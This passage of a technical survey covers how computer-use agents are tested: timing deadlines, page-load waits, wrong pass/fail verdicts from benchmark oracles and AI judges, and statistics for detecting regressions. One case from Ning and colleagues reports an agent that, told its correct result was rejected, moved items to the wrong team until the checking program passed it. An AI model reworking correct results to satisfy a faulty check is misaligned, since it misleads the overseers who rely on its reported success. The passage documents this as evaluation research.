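| Balloon at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Named balloon among others, 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

At 2 pixels per second, the balloon moved so little during the response that the original click still hit it. Restarting turned all 100 successes into failures. Chen and Wang attribute this to the extra delay of up to 6.1 seconds, during which the balloon kept moving. Restarting worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed still.

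The failure at 2 pixels per second probably depends on details of the restart rule. The harness ran the model again once the balloon had moved six pixels, which takes three seconds at that speed. At 1 pixel per second it takes six seconds, and the model had probably finished by then, so the restart column may show no restarts in that row. A restarted click is aimed at a more recent position, so it should land no further from the balloon than the original click if the second call takes no longer than the first. Either the second call was slower or something else, such as another restart, added to the delay. A different rule or a faster model might have done better.

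Updating an action took about a thousandth of a second, but it can't fix an action of the wrong kind. When the trading signal reverses from buy to sell, correcting the coordinates doesn't help, and the model has to decide again. Chronotope, the harness Chen and Wang propose, therefore checks each pending action and either keeps it, updates it or asks the model for a new decision.

The near-perfect scores for updating depend on routines written for each task, which specify in advance what may go out of date. In a real application, the harness would have to recognize that the button now at the bottom of the page is the one the model chose when it was at the top. The five tasks are also synthetic, with one clear target and usually one action. Even so, with the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updated clicks hit a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second in only 69 of 100 runs, though the original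 clicks never hit it.

The harness greatly affected how fast the same model could respond. With a 16-second limit, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 100% of runs in Chronotope and 88% in Agent S3. With an eight-second limit, it still succeeded in every run in Chronotope but in none in Agent S3. Agent S3 spends about half of its response time writing out checks, analysis and plans. Those steps may be worth the time on a long office task, but ChronotopeGym has no such tasks. A harness that raises a model's score on OSWorld could therefore lower it on a screen with deadlines.

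### Correct but late

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter deadlines in a separate experiment. A prompt to press one of three keys, such as F12 or Enter, appeared on the screen for a fraction of a second. The agent was told which keys were possible but not which one it would have to press.

An ordinary agent, built on the model Holo-3.1-35B-A3B, waited for the prompt, then looked at it and wrote out an action, which typically took 567 milliseconds. In the alternative setup, the same model prepared a list of responses before the prompt appeared, such as "if the prompt asks for F12, press F12". It then only had to pick the matching entry, which took about 325 milliseconds.

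With a limit of 650 milliseconds, the ordinary agent succeeded in 21 of 42 runs and the prepared agent in 33, a significant difference in a paired test. Neither pressed a wrong key. With 500 milliseconds, the ordinary agent never succeeded and the prepared agent succeeded 28 times. With two seconds, both succeeded nearly every time. Since both used the same model and did the same task, the experiment is good evidence that the ordinary agent often failed only because it was slow.

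"Correct but late" doesn't describe every model tested. Preparation raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success from 34% to 78% over 126 pairs of runs, but in the first third of those pairs, the ordinary agent pressed a wrong key 57% of the time, so many of its failures were errors of choice as well as timing.

Preparing actions helps only if the possible responses can be listed in advance. On 39 browser tasks with deadlines, the ordinary agent solved seven and the agent that prepared actions solved six. The agent that prepared actions solved four tasks that the ordinary agent failed, on live dashboards where the right response was predictable. It failed five that the ordinary agent solved, which needed several steps or information that appeared late.

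Dong and colleagues also collected 19 documented time limits from real systems, which give some idea of when an agent's speed matters:

| | Time available |
|---|---|
| Second click of a double-click in Windows | 0.5 seconds |
| Short message at the edge of an Android screen | 2 or 3.5 seconds |
| Notification banner in Windows 11 | 5 seconds |
| One-time code from an authenticator app | 30 seconds |
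| Login approval request in the security app Duo | 60 seconds |

An agent that responds in 0.6 seconds can meet nearly all of these limits. The shortest limit, for a double-click, rarely matters because a harness sends both clicks as one action. The agent that took 5.3 seconds in ChronotopeGym would be too slow for the Android messages and the Windows banner. It would have plenty of time to enter a login code, unless the code was about to expire when the agent took the screenshot.

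### Changes between screenshots

The 39 browser tasks come from DynaCU-Bench, which Li and Shi (2026) introduced in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*. The full benchmark has 100 tasks involving videos, rotating product displays, live dashboards, brief notifications, spoken instructions and simple games. An ordinary agent takes one screenshot per step, typically every three to five seconds, and receives no audio. In one task, it must count the customer reviews containing the word "excellent" on a page that shows one review at a time and changes it every few seconds.

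Eleven models scored between 4% and 38% as ordinary agents. Li and Shi then added a program that checks the screen about three times a second, saves up to five changed frames per step, transcribes speech and has the model note down what it sees. Scores rose to between 25% and 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, rising from 38% to 82%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, rising from 21% to 69%.

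Only part of this gain comes from seeing changes between screenshots. The program also gives the model a list of the buttons and fields on the page and a tidier record of earlier steps, and these alone raised Claude's score to 57%. Some of the rest comes from hearing speech, which an ordinary agent can't do however fast it is. With everything else in place, the extra frames raised Claude's score by ten points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by six, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by twelve. Three runs of the full system with Claude scored 82%, 78% and 76%, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

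The ten tasks with brief notifications and banners are closest to the "missed" failure in ChronotopeGym. Claude's score on them rose from four to nine, which is consistent with it having missed messages before. However, ten tasks are too few to be sure, and the better page description may also have helped.

Watching more closely also slows the agent down. Claude needed fewer steps per task with the added program, but Li and Shi's averages imply that each step took 9.6 seconds instead of 3.8. An agent can therefore miss fewer messages and still respond too late. On the games, five models together solved nine of 50 tasks with the program and 15 without it. Li and Shi attribute the drop to the added delay, though a difference of six tasks is weak evidence for any cause.

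Grok-4 is a clearer example of an agent responding too late. Each call took 80 to 180 seconds, so it ran out of time after one or two steps on harder tasks. It scored 4% as an ordinary agent. A faster variant scored 19%, although the two models may differ in more than speed.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 desktop tasks built around information that appears and disappears between screenshots. In one task, a page briefly shows a message to click "Refresh" because of a cache error. An ordinary agent missed the message and kept clicking "Login".

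The best ordinary agent solved 15.1% of these tasks, and a system that also used a recording of the screen solved 22.1%. Selecting useful frames from the recording added only 2.3 points, or three to four tasks. Most of the remaining gain came from a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, which reviewed the agent's progress. When the agent's own smaller model reviewed it instead, the system scored 11.3%, less than the ordinary agent. The benchmark also has no comparison version in which the messages stay on the screen, so its low scores could reflect difficult tasks as much as missed messages. ChronotopeGym's Paused condition provides a similar comparison.

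Agents that can choose how long to watch don't always choose well. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets 499 tasks in a replica of a short-video app, where the agent can take a screenshot or record a clip of any length. People succeeded on 94.0% of the tasks while watching 9.7% of the available video. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model, succeeded on 69.3% and watched 11.9%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 succeeded on 43.8% and watched 5.6%, while its successor, Seed-1.8, succeeded on 65.6% and watched 25.1%. An agent that records longer clips may see what it needs but have less time left to act, although this test sets no deadlines.

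### Acting before the page has loaded

An agent can also act too early. If the harness takes a screenshot while a page is loading, the model may mistake a blank area or a partly loaded list for the result of its last action. Many harnesses therefore wait a fixed time after every action.

Meituan, a large Chinese platform for food delivery, hotels and other local services, uses GUI agents to test its own apps. The tests run on many kinds of phone and network, where loading takes from under a second to tens of seconds. To be safe, the agents waited 20 seconds after each action. *WAITLENS* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the time lost to this rule in recordings from four cheap phones on slow networks.

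Two people marked the moment when each page showed enough for the agent's next decision, and a third settled disagreements. The page was ready within seven seconds after half of the 468 clicks, and within 20 seconds after 463 of them. Waiting took up 42% of the time in the intervals studied, nearly as much as the model calls, and 63% of the waiting came after the page was ready. Removing this idle time alone would have shortened the intervals by about 27%.

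WaitLens replaces the fixed wait with a small vision model, a version of Qwen3-VL-2B trained to recognise finished pages. The program takes a screenshot every quarter of a second. The model compares it with the screen before the action and up to four recent screenshots, then labels the page "ready" or "not ready". The harness moves on after two "ready" labels in a row or after 20 seconds, whichever comes first.

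At the start of a wait, most pages are still loading and the model has few earlier screenshots to use. During training, it could therefore learn to associate a short history with "not ready" and ignore what the screenshots show. To prevent this, Ikeura and colleagues made additional training examples from the same recordings, varying the time between screenshots and choosing the length of the history independently of the elapsed time. This raised the model's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.1%, compared with 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-2B before any training.

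The trained model's remaining errors mostly make the agent act too early. It classified 24.6% of unfinished pages as ready, but only 2.9% of finished pages as unready.

The researchers then applied different waiting rules to recordings of 3,868 interactions from Meituan's daily tests.

| Waiting rule | Average wait | Screenshots taken too early |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 20 seconds | 20.0 seconds | 0.13% |
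| Fixed, 10 seconds | 10.0 seconds | 2.25% |
| Fixed, 5 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 8.04% |
| Fixed, 3 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 13.16% |
| WaitLens | 2.2 seconds | 15.64% |
| Fixed, 2 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 23.60% |

WaitLens saves nearly 18 seconds per action compared with Meituan's 20-second rule, or about three minutes on a ten-action task, but it makes premature screenshots 120 times as common. If they occurred independently, a ten-action task would have an 82% chance of at least one, compared with about 1% under Meituan's rule. Not every premature screenshot leads to a mistake, since the agent may recognise that the page is still loading and wait.

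WaitLens has a small advantage over a fixed wait of three seconds, waiting 0.8 seconds less on average but taking 2.5 percentage points more of its screenshots too early. Ikeura and colleagues reply that a tester would have to measure loading times first to know that three seconds was suitable. This is fair, because loading times varied greatly between their own samples. Pages in these recordings were ready after about two seconds on average, whereas the median on the cheap phones was seven seconds. For the same reason, the comparison is weak evidence of how WaitLens would perform on the slow phones for which Meituan chose the long wait.

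Some of the early screenshots would be hard to recognize as early from the image alone. In one, a shop's name was visible but its list of offers hadn't appeared, and the empty space could have been part of the design. In another, the page looked complete, but a voucher price changed a moment later. Ikeura and colleagues suggest telling the model what the agent has just done and what the agent is testing, so that the model can predict what should appear on the page.

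The recordings also can't show whether shorter waits make the agent fail more tasks. In a live app, a premature screenshot could lead to a wrong click, a different page and further errors, but a recording always continues the same way. To find out, Meituan would have to run the same tasks live with both waiting rules and compare success rates as well as time.

### How waiting and pausing affect test results

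Pausing a task while the agent thinks can hide timing failures. Chen and Wang gave Agent S3 less and less time to click a notification. Its success rate stayed at 96% in the Paused condition, where the clock stopped while the agent was thinking, but fell in the Live condition, where the clock kept running. Tests based on saved screenshots resemble the Paused condition because the screen can't change. Applications keep running in OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld, but according to Chen and Wang's comparison of benchmarks, late actions aren't penalised. A slow agent can therefore score well on these benchmarks and fail on a screen with deadlines.

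An agent can't pause most live websites while it decides. Jiang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) that pages often shift after loading, for example when an advertisement arrives late, and that an outside program has no standard way to freeze them.

A long wait can hide failures too. Under Meituan's 20-second rule, an agent almost never encounters a half-loaded page, so its test results don't show how it would handle one. If customers then use the same agent with a one-second wait, it may click on pages that aren't ready.

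The long wait also causes failures that a shorter one would avoid, because an error message that stays on the screen for four seconds is gone before the agent looks. Even the two-second wait in Li and Shi's harness is long enough for the shorter kind of Android message to disappear. To predict performance in real use, a tester should therefore copy the real product's waiting rule, and can also try a shorter and a longer wait to see which failures appear.

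When the tester doesn't control timing, the effects of timing can look like randomness. Suppose an agent always chooses the right button in a notification that lasts four seconds, and its response time is equally likely to fall anywhere between three and five seconds. It succeeds in half of its runs, and its pass^3 is 0.13. If the model's server becomes half a second faster, success rises to 75% and pass^3 to 0.42. If it becomes a full second faster, success reaches 100% and pass^3 reaches 1. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would think the agent had become reliable, although its choices hadn't changed.

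Dong and colleagues had this problem with a version of their task that had five possible keys. They set a 900-millisecond limit because the ordinary agent had succeeded in half of its trial runs at that limit, but in the main experiment it succeeded in all 42 runs. Its typical response had become about 100 milliseconds faster, on the same server and with the same settings. They attribute this change to the server, but they attribute similar swings in other experiments to the random seeds they had drawn, so the cause isn't entirely clear.

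Variation in timing may explain some of the cases where an agent completes an OSWorld task in one run and fails it in another. Setting the temperature to 0 wouldn't remove these differences in outcome, because the model's server and the applications would still vary in speed.

A tester can check for this by recording when each screenshot was taken, when the agent committed to its action and when the application received it. If the failed actions arrived just after the deadline and the successful ones just before it, timing is the likely cause. If the tester controls the application, rerunning the task with the clock stopped is a more direct check, because a flip caused by a deadline should disappear.

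Testers need the recorded actions as well as the times to distinguish slowness from failures that look like it. In one of Dong and colleagues' experiments, the prompt appeared after four quiet seconds, and the ordinary agent failed all 42 runs. The agent had taken about eight screenshots with nothing to do, then begun writing its commands in a format that the harness rejected.

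## When the pass/fail check is wrong

An agent can also finish a task correctly and on time and still fail the test because the oracle, the check that decides whether a run passes, makes a mistake. This is called an oracle false negative, or false failure. An oracle can also pass a run that didn't satisfy the task, which is called a false pass. The verdicts alone don't show whether the agent or the oracle was at fault.

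### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how often failing verdicts are wrong. They reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and sorted them into genuine agent failures, false failures, broken tasks that no agent could have completed as released, and unclear cases. (The first author is not the Dong of the key-pressing experiment above.)

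Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read the reasoning, actions and screenshots of all 150 runs. They disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure on 74. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 others without seeing the AI labels. When the groups agreed, their label was final, and otherwise a majority vote decided. The other 46 runs were labelled only by the AI judges.

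Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. Sixteen (10.7%) were false failures and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks. Another five runs were unclear.

| | What the oracle reads | Failures reviewed | False failures | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final files and settings | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page elements | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
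| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, for questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts about books that recommended a single book, but the text-matching check rejected its answer. One broken OSWorld task involves the battery percentage, but the folder where Linux lists power supplies was empty on the virtual machine, so there was no percentage to find. On AssistantBench, search engines returned errors or CAPTCHAs.

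The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Finding no wrong verdicts in 24 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and finding five in 23 is compatible with a rate from 10% to 42%.

The total also depends on who labels the runs and what evidence they see. On the 104 runs that both AI judges and both human groups labelled, the share of the check's verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by Claude to 20.2% by one of the human groups. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

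Because the sample contains only failures, the audit can't estimate how often oracles pass runs that should fail.

### Reviewing every task in a benchmark

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reviewed passes as well. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified, checked by hand every run that the scripts had passed, and found no false passes. There were about 202 passes, so a false-pass rate above 1.5% would probably have produced at least one.

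Two researchers reviewed the agent's roughly 159 failures to find tasks it had actually completed. One found 37 and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. Counting those 34 as successes raises the agent's score from 55.9% to about 65%.

Some of the rejected runs had taken an unexpected route. In one task, the agent had to set Chrome's language to Korean, and it used a command instead of the settings page. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it shows. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepts only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In a third, the agent had to add a column to a table that uses columns A and B. It used column D, but the script checked only column C. The instruction is arguably at fault in this case.

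At 21%, the share of false failures is about twice the 10.7% in the audit by Dong and colleagues. The agent's skill may explain part of the gap. Suppose an oracle rejects 5% of valid results. For an agent that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks, false failures make up 3% of all recorded failures. For one that succeeds on 90%, they make up 31%, because it has few genuine failures. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 22.4% in the same study, fits this pattern. The published scores of eight AI judges imply that 8% to 11% of its recorded failures were false. (The range exists because the eight sets of scores imply different numbers of successes, although all eight judged the same runs.)

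Today's leading agents pass more than 85% of these tasks, so errors in the pass/fail check could account for a large share of their remaining failures. The scripts rejected about 14% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's valid results. That rate can't apply to every leading agent, because it would limit scores to about 86% and one agent has since reached 90.2%. Either that agent's routes match the scripts better or the maintainers have repaired some of the scripts.

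In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the failures of GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a shortened WebArena. They gave the model a structured memory of its progress and a limit of 15 or 25 steps, and ran it with and without written guidance on how to do each task.

| Tasks solved, out of 165 | Original verdicts | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
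| Memory and guidance, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guidance, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers changed 47 of the 468 failures (10%) to successes. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text and a different order when the instruction didn't specify one. They didn't accept a half-completed form or a claim of success supported only by the agent's own notes.

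The corrections changed comparisons as well as totals. By the original verdicts, the agent without guidance passed six fewer tasks when given ten extra steps; after review, it passed only one fewer. Guidance appeared to make no difference at 15 steps, but in the corrected scores the agent passed three more tasks with it. With one run per task, all of these differences could be due to chance. But the review used the same runs, so the shift from six tasks to one comes entirely from correcting the oracle's verdicts.

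Gan and colleagues didn't review passes, but the scripts do pass wrong results on websites. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by experts. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that the experts rejected 16% of the runs that scripts had passed. The rejection rate was 21% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task whose correct answer was "N/A", where the oracle accepted an empty answer from an agent that had stopped after one action.

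Pass/fail checks for professional software can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official scripts for 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam by giving the scripts prepared results. For 27 tasks, the script accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. Across the benchmarks in that study, accepting wrong results was the more common defect. One script for an option-pricing task never checked the exercise boundary, which the task required.

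### How oracle errors imitate agent faults

Let p be the agent's true success rate, r the chance that the oracle rejects a valid result, and f the chance that it passes a failed one. The recorded success rate is

m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent always succeeds, but in 30% of its runs on each task it takes a valid route that the pass/fail check rejects. The recorded success rate is 0.70, and pass^5 is 0.70^5, or about 0.17. If the agent instead takes the rejected route every time on 30% of the tasks and never on the others, pass^5 is 0.70.

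| | pass^1 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rejected route in a random 30% of runs | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.998 |
| Rejected route in every run of 30% of tasks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agents in the middle and bottom rows have made no mistakes. However, the middle one looks erratic, and the bottom one looks steady but unable to do some of the work.

False passes mainly inflate pass@k. If an agent never succeeds and the oracle passes 10% of failed runs at random, pass@10 is 0.65.

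A tester who has measured r and f can recover the true success rate by solving the equation for p:

p = (m − f) / (1 − r − f)

This doesn't recover pass^k, which also depends on whether the errors recur on the same tasks. The tester also can't safely reuse r for another agent, because the scripts rejected 14% of Claude's valid results but, based on the same eight sets of scores, 21% to 27% of UI-TARS's.

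Oracle errors can also look like a lack of robustness. A redesign could break the script for the TripAdvisor task described earlier. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes some WebArena checks that also depend on finding a particular page element. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks both before and after a redesign, but the redesign renames a field that the oracle needs for a fifth of the tasks. The recorded rate drops from 90% to 72%, a relative loss of 20%. More runs won't expose the error, because the oracle marks the same tasks as failed every time.

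Changes to stored content can have the same effect. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek models write checking programs, then changed the starting data but not the instruction or the program. One task required a garden plot to keep its initial status, and the program had stored the original value, "Active", as the right answer. When the plot started as "Dormant" instead, the program rejected runs that left it unchanged and accepted one that wrongly switched it to "Active". The agents in this study act through programming interfaces, not screens.

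Of 192 such programs, 172 judged every test result correctly with the original data and 164 did so after a relevant change. Changes to unrelated data didn't alter any verdicts.

A false failure can cause a real one if the agent is told about it. In another of Ning and colleagues' cases, an agent assigned its work to the right team, but the checking program rejected the result. The agent was told only that the result wasn't accepted, so it moved two items to the wrong team, and the program passed it. The OSWorld retry experiments described earlier carry the same risk, because the script's result determined whether the agent had to try again.

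### What a stable oracle needs

These errors suggest four requirements:

- The same final state, including any answer the agent gives, always receives the same verdict. Otherwise the oracle creates flips of its own.
- Every valid route and result passes.
- A perturbation that leaves the correct outcome unchanged leaves the verdict unchanged.
- Real faults fail, including missing items, wrong items and damage to something the task didn't mention.

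A check that passes every run will never reject a valid result, and one that fails every run will never miss a fault, so a tester needs prepared examples of both good and bad results. For the few tasks that specify a method, the check needs the record of actions as well as the final state.

#### Script checks

A script normally gives the same verdict on the same stored data, but the audits above show that scripts often reject valid results. Tran and colleagues distinguish checks that read stored data, such as a database row, from checks that read the visible screen, which they use when an app doesn't store the relevant fact in an accessible place. A new theme or layout can break only the checks that read the screen.

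Scripts catch only the faults their authors anticipated. *ComponentBench* lists, for each task, wrong results that are close to the right one. If one of its interfaces has a "Save" or "Apply" button, a selection counts only after the agent presses it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measured detection by inserting faults into computer-use workflows. Checks on the final result caught 823 of them, and comparisons of the output with a correct run caught 6,394. Another 5,929 went unnoticed, though some may have been harmless.

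#### Full-state comparison

A pass/fail check can instead compare everything an app has stored with the target state, as OpenApps does. This catches unrequested changes that a script might miss, and colours and fonts don't affect the comparison. But if the tester adds contacts or events, the target state has to include them.

The method suits small apps with one correct result. On an ordinary desktop, opening a program can update logs, caches and the list of recent files, so two valid runs rarely leave the machine in the same state. The tester has to decide which differences to ignore, and any of those could be the result of a fault.

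#### AI judges

An AI judge can recognise "Mount Huashan" as a correct name without a list of permitted spellings. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three such judges with human labels on two sets of web runs. The table shows false passes as a share of the runs that people labelled failures, and false failures as a share of the runs that people labelled successes.

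| Judge and model | False passes, 140 runs | False failures, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False failures, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

In all four comparisons, a stronger model reduced false passes but increased false failures. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it processes the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

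That is still not enough for a reliability test. A judge that rejects 32% of valid results at random would give a perfect agent a pass^5 of 0.15. But some of those rejections may be correct. After seeing the judge's reasoning, the people who labelled the 106 runs changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had called successful, and rejected eight under their own guidelines.

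AI judges and scripts make different errors. Ning and colleagues used both to check the same results from tasks involving sets of items. Some of the results had a fault, such as a missing file. Their generated scripts passed 3.5% of the faulty results and the AI judge passed 31.7%, but the scripts passed only 77.8% of the valid results, compared with 98.6% for the judge.

Screenshots can omit facts that determine whether a run passed, so Cui and colleagues let their judge run commands and open applications on the machine after the agent had finished. This judge agreed with the human labels on 92.9% of Claude's runs, compared with 84.7% for a judge that had only the recorded actions and the last 15 screenshots. The same judge appeared only 83.1% accurate when measured against OSWorld's scripts, because of errors in the scripts. Such a judge must not change what it inspects, or a second check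 could give a different result.

AI judges can give different verdicts on identical input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 compared each of 50 pairs of chat answers ten times and gave mixed verdicts on 10 pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that about 14% of such verdicts changed on a rerun at temperature 1. Judging chat answers is a different task from judging GUI runs, and in *Hippo* repeated judging of agent runs gave consistent labels on 24 of 25. Still, a tester who uses an AI judge for pass^k should have it judge some runs several times. *VeriCUA* (2026) lets its judge abstain when repeated checks disagree, which keeps doubtful runs from counting as agent failures.

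A disturbance such as a misleading banner may also affect the judge, since the judge sees it too. This is a particular concern for RealGUINoise, which used GPT-5.5 to judge both clean and disturbed runs. One could test for this by showing the judge the same outcome with and without the disturbance.

### Injecting defects into an oracle

Programmers sometimes check their tests by adding bugs to a program and seeing whether the tests detect them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) applies this method to the oracle of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by calling software tools. τ-bench has no graphical interface, but its oracle compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce, so the results are relevant to full-state comparison.

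Chen wrote eight checks, which correspond to three of the four requirements.

| Requirement | Chen's checks |
|---|---|
| Same state, same verdict | Scoring doesn't change the state; scoring twice gives the same result; the order of runs doesn't matter; an error during scoring leaves the state intact; the agent's final state survives the end of the run |
| Valid results pass | The reference solution passes; an accepted alternative spelling passes |
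| Real faults fail | Doing nothing fails, even if the agent says the right words |
| Perturbations don't matter | None |

Chen then inserted seven classes of defect, one at a time. Three leave the database or the record of actions in the wrong state after scoring. The other four make the oracle's verdict depend on the order of runs, or make the oracle pass every run, ignore the database, or require exact wording. Chen tested 21 versions of these defects on two parts of τ-bench and one artificial domain, for 63 combinations. In 57 of them, the altered oracle demonstrably behaved differently from the original, and the checks caught 54 of those.

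The checks missed three of the 57 defects. All three were the same defect, an oracle that hides its own internal errors, which was missed in each of the three settings. The check for such errors never received one, so it reported that it didn't apply. The checks raised no false alarms on the correct oracle. But Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so the result of 54 out of 57 can't be used to predict how many unknown defects the checks would find.

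They do catch one error that had already caused damage. To compute the expected result, τ-bench's oracle resets the database, runs the reference solution, and leaves the database in the resulting state. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which never reads the database again. But Chen's harness scored each run a second time after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

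Chen replayed the recorded actions from all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the ranking of the agents changed.

| | Faulty scoring | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

Scoring a finished run twice, or scoring a run where the agent did nothing, would have exposed this fault before anyone compared the agents.

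The same approach works on graphical apps. *Trace2World* (2026) requires its pass/fail checks to give no credit for the untouched starting state, to fail a run with the wrong item and to pass a run that takes a legitimate alternative route. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes loading prepared final states directly into phone apps and running the check on each. Some of these states are complete, and others have missing, extra or incorrect changes.

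Chen couldn't apply the full set of checks to a second benchmark because its software didn't let an outside program construct the correct final state. A GUI tester can often get around this by recording one successful run. Replaying that run on every changed version of the interface, with the clicks adjusted to the new layout, also covers the requirement that Chen's checks leave out. If the pass/fail check rejects the correct result on one of those versions, the agents' failures on that version aren't evidence against them.

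## Telling a regression from run-to-run variation

A failure after an update may be due to chance, even when the oracle is right. A regression is a real drop in the success rate after someone changes the model, the harness or the app. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without notice.

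A single run after such an update is weak evidence either way. The worse agent is about four times as likely to fail (29% against 7%) but only slightly less likely to succeed. A team that thought there was a 10% chance of this much damage should raise that to 32% after one failed run, or lower it to 8% after one successful run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a developer who sees a failure may be unable to tell whether it comes from a defect, chance in the model's output or the environment.

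### Testing a success rate

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's open-source testing program, runs each scenario many times and computes a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate. Testers set a required rate, such as 0.85. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above that rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

Suppose an agent passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at least 0.85, and 90% of its test runs succeed. The interval is about 0.79 to 0.96 with 50 runs and 0.83 to 0.94 with 100, so both results are inconclusive. With 200 runs, the lower end rises to 0.851 and the agent passes.

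AgentAssay uses a different rule to compare two versions. The new version fails if its success rate is significantly lower than the old version's and the observed drop is at least a set minimum, such as ten percentage points. It passes if there is no significant drop and the test had a high enough chance of detecting a drop of that minimum size if one had happened (its power). Any other result is inconclusive.

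The minimum prevents a team from blocking a release over a tiny but statistically significant fall. It also weakens the test more than Bhardwaj allows for. If the minimum and the true fall are both ten points, the observed fall will be below the minimum about half the time, so the rule can't detect the fall much more than half the time, however many runs the team makes. Bhardwaj's proof wrongly gives a power of 90% in this case. A team that wants to catch ten-point falls needs a minimum well below ten.

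### How many runs a comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates of the old and new versions, and m their average. For two independent groups of runs, at 5% significance and 80% power, the number of runs needed per version is about

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the fall from 0.93 to 0.71 takes about 47 runs per version. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes about 199, and one from 0.90 to 0.85 about 686. Bhardwaj's formula tests only for falls, not improvements, which reduces the 199 runs to about 155.

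A team that tests 50 unchanged scenarios at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. AgentAssay corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest of the 50 p-values with 0.05/50, or 0.001. If only one scenario has regressed, detecting it takes more than twice as many runs as it would without the correction.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A large regression is often obvious long before the planned runs are finished. But if a tester repeats an ordinary significance test after every batch and stops at the first significant result, false alarms become more common. With ten equal batches, they occur about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

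AgentAssay instead uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a success rate of 0.90 is acceptable and 0.80 is not, and the team accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After a success, add ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.118. After a failure, add ln(0.20/0.10), which is 0.693.
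3. Stop and pass the agent if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.
4. Stop and fail the agent if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89.
5. Otherwise, run the agent again.

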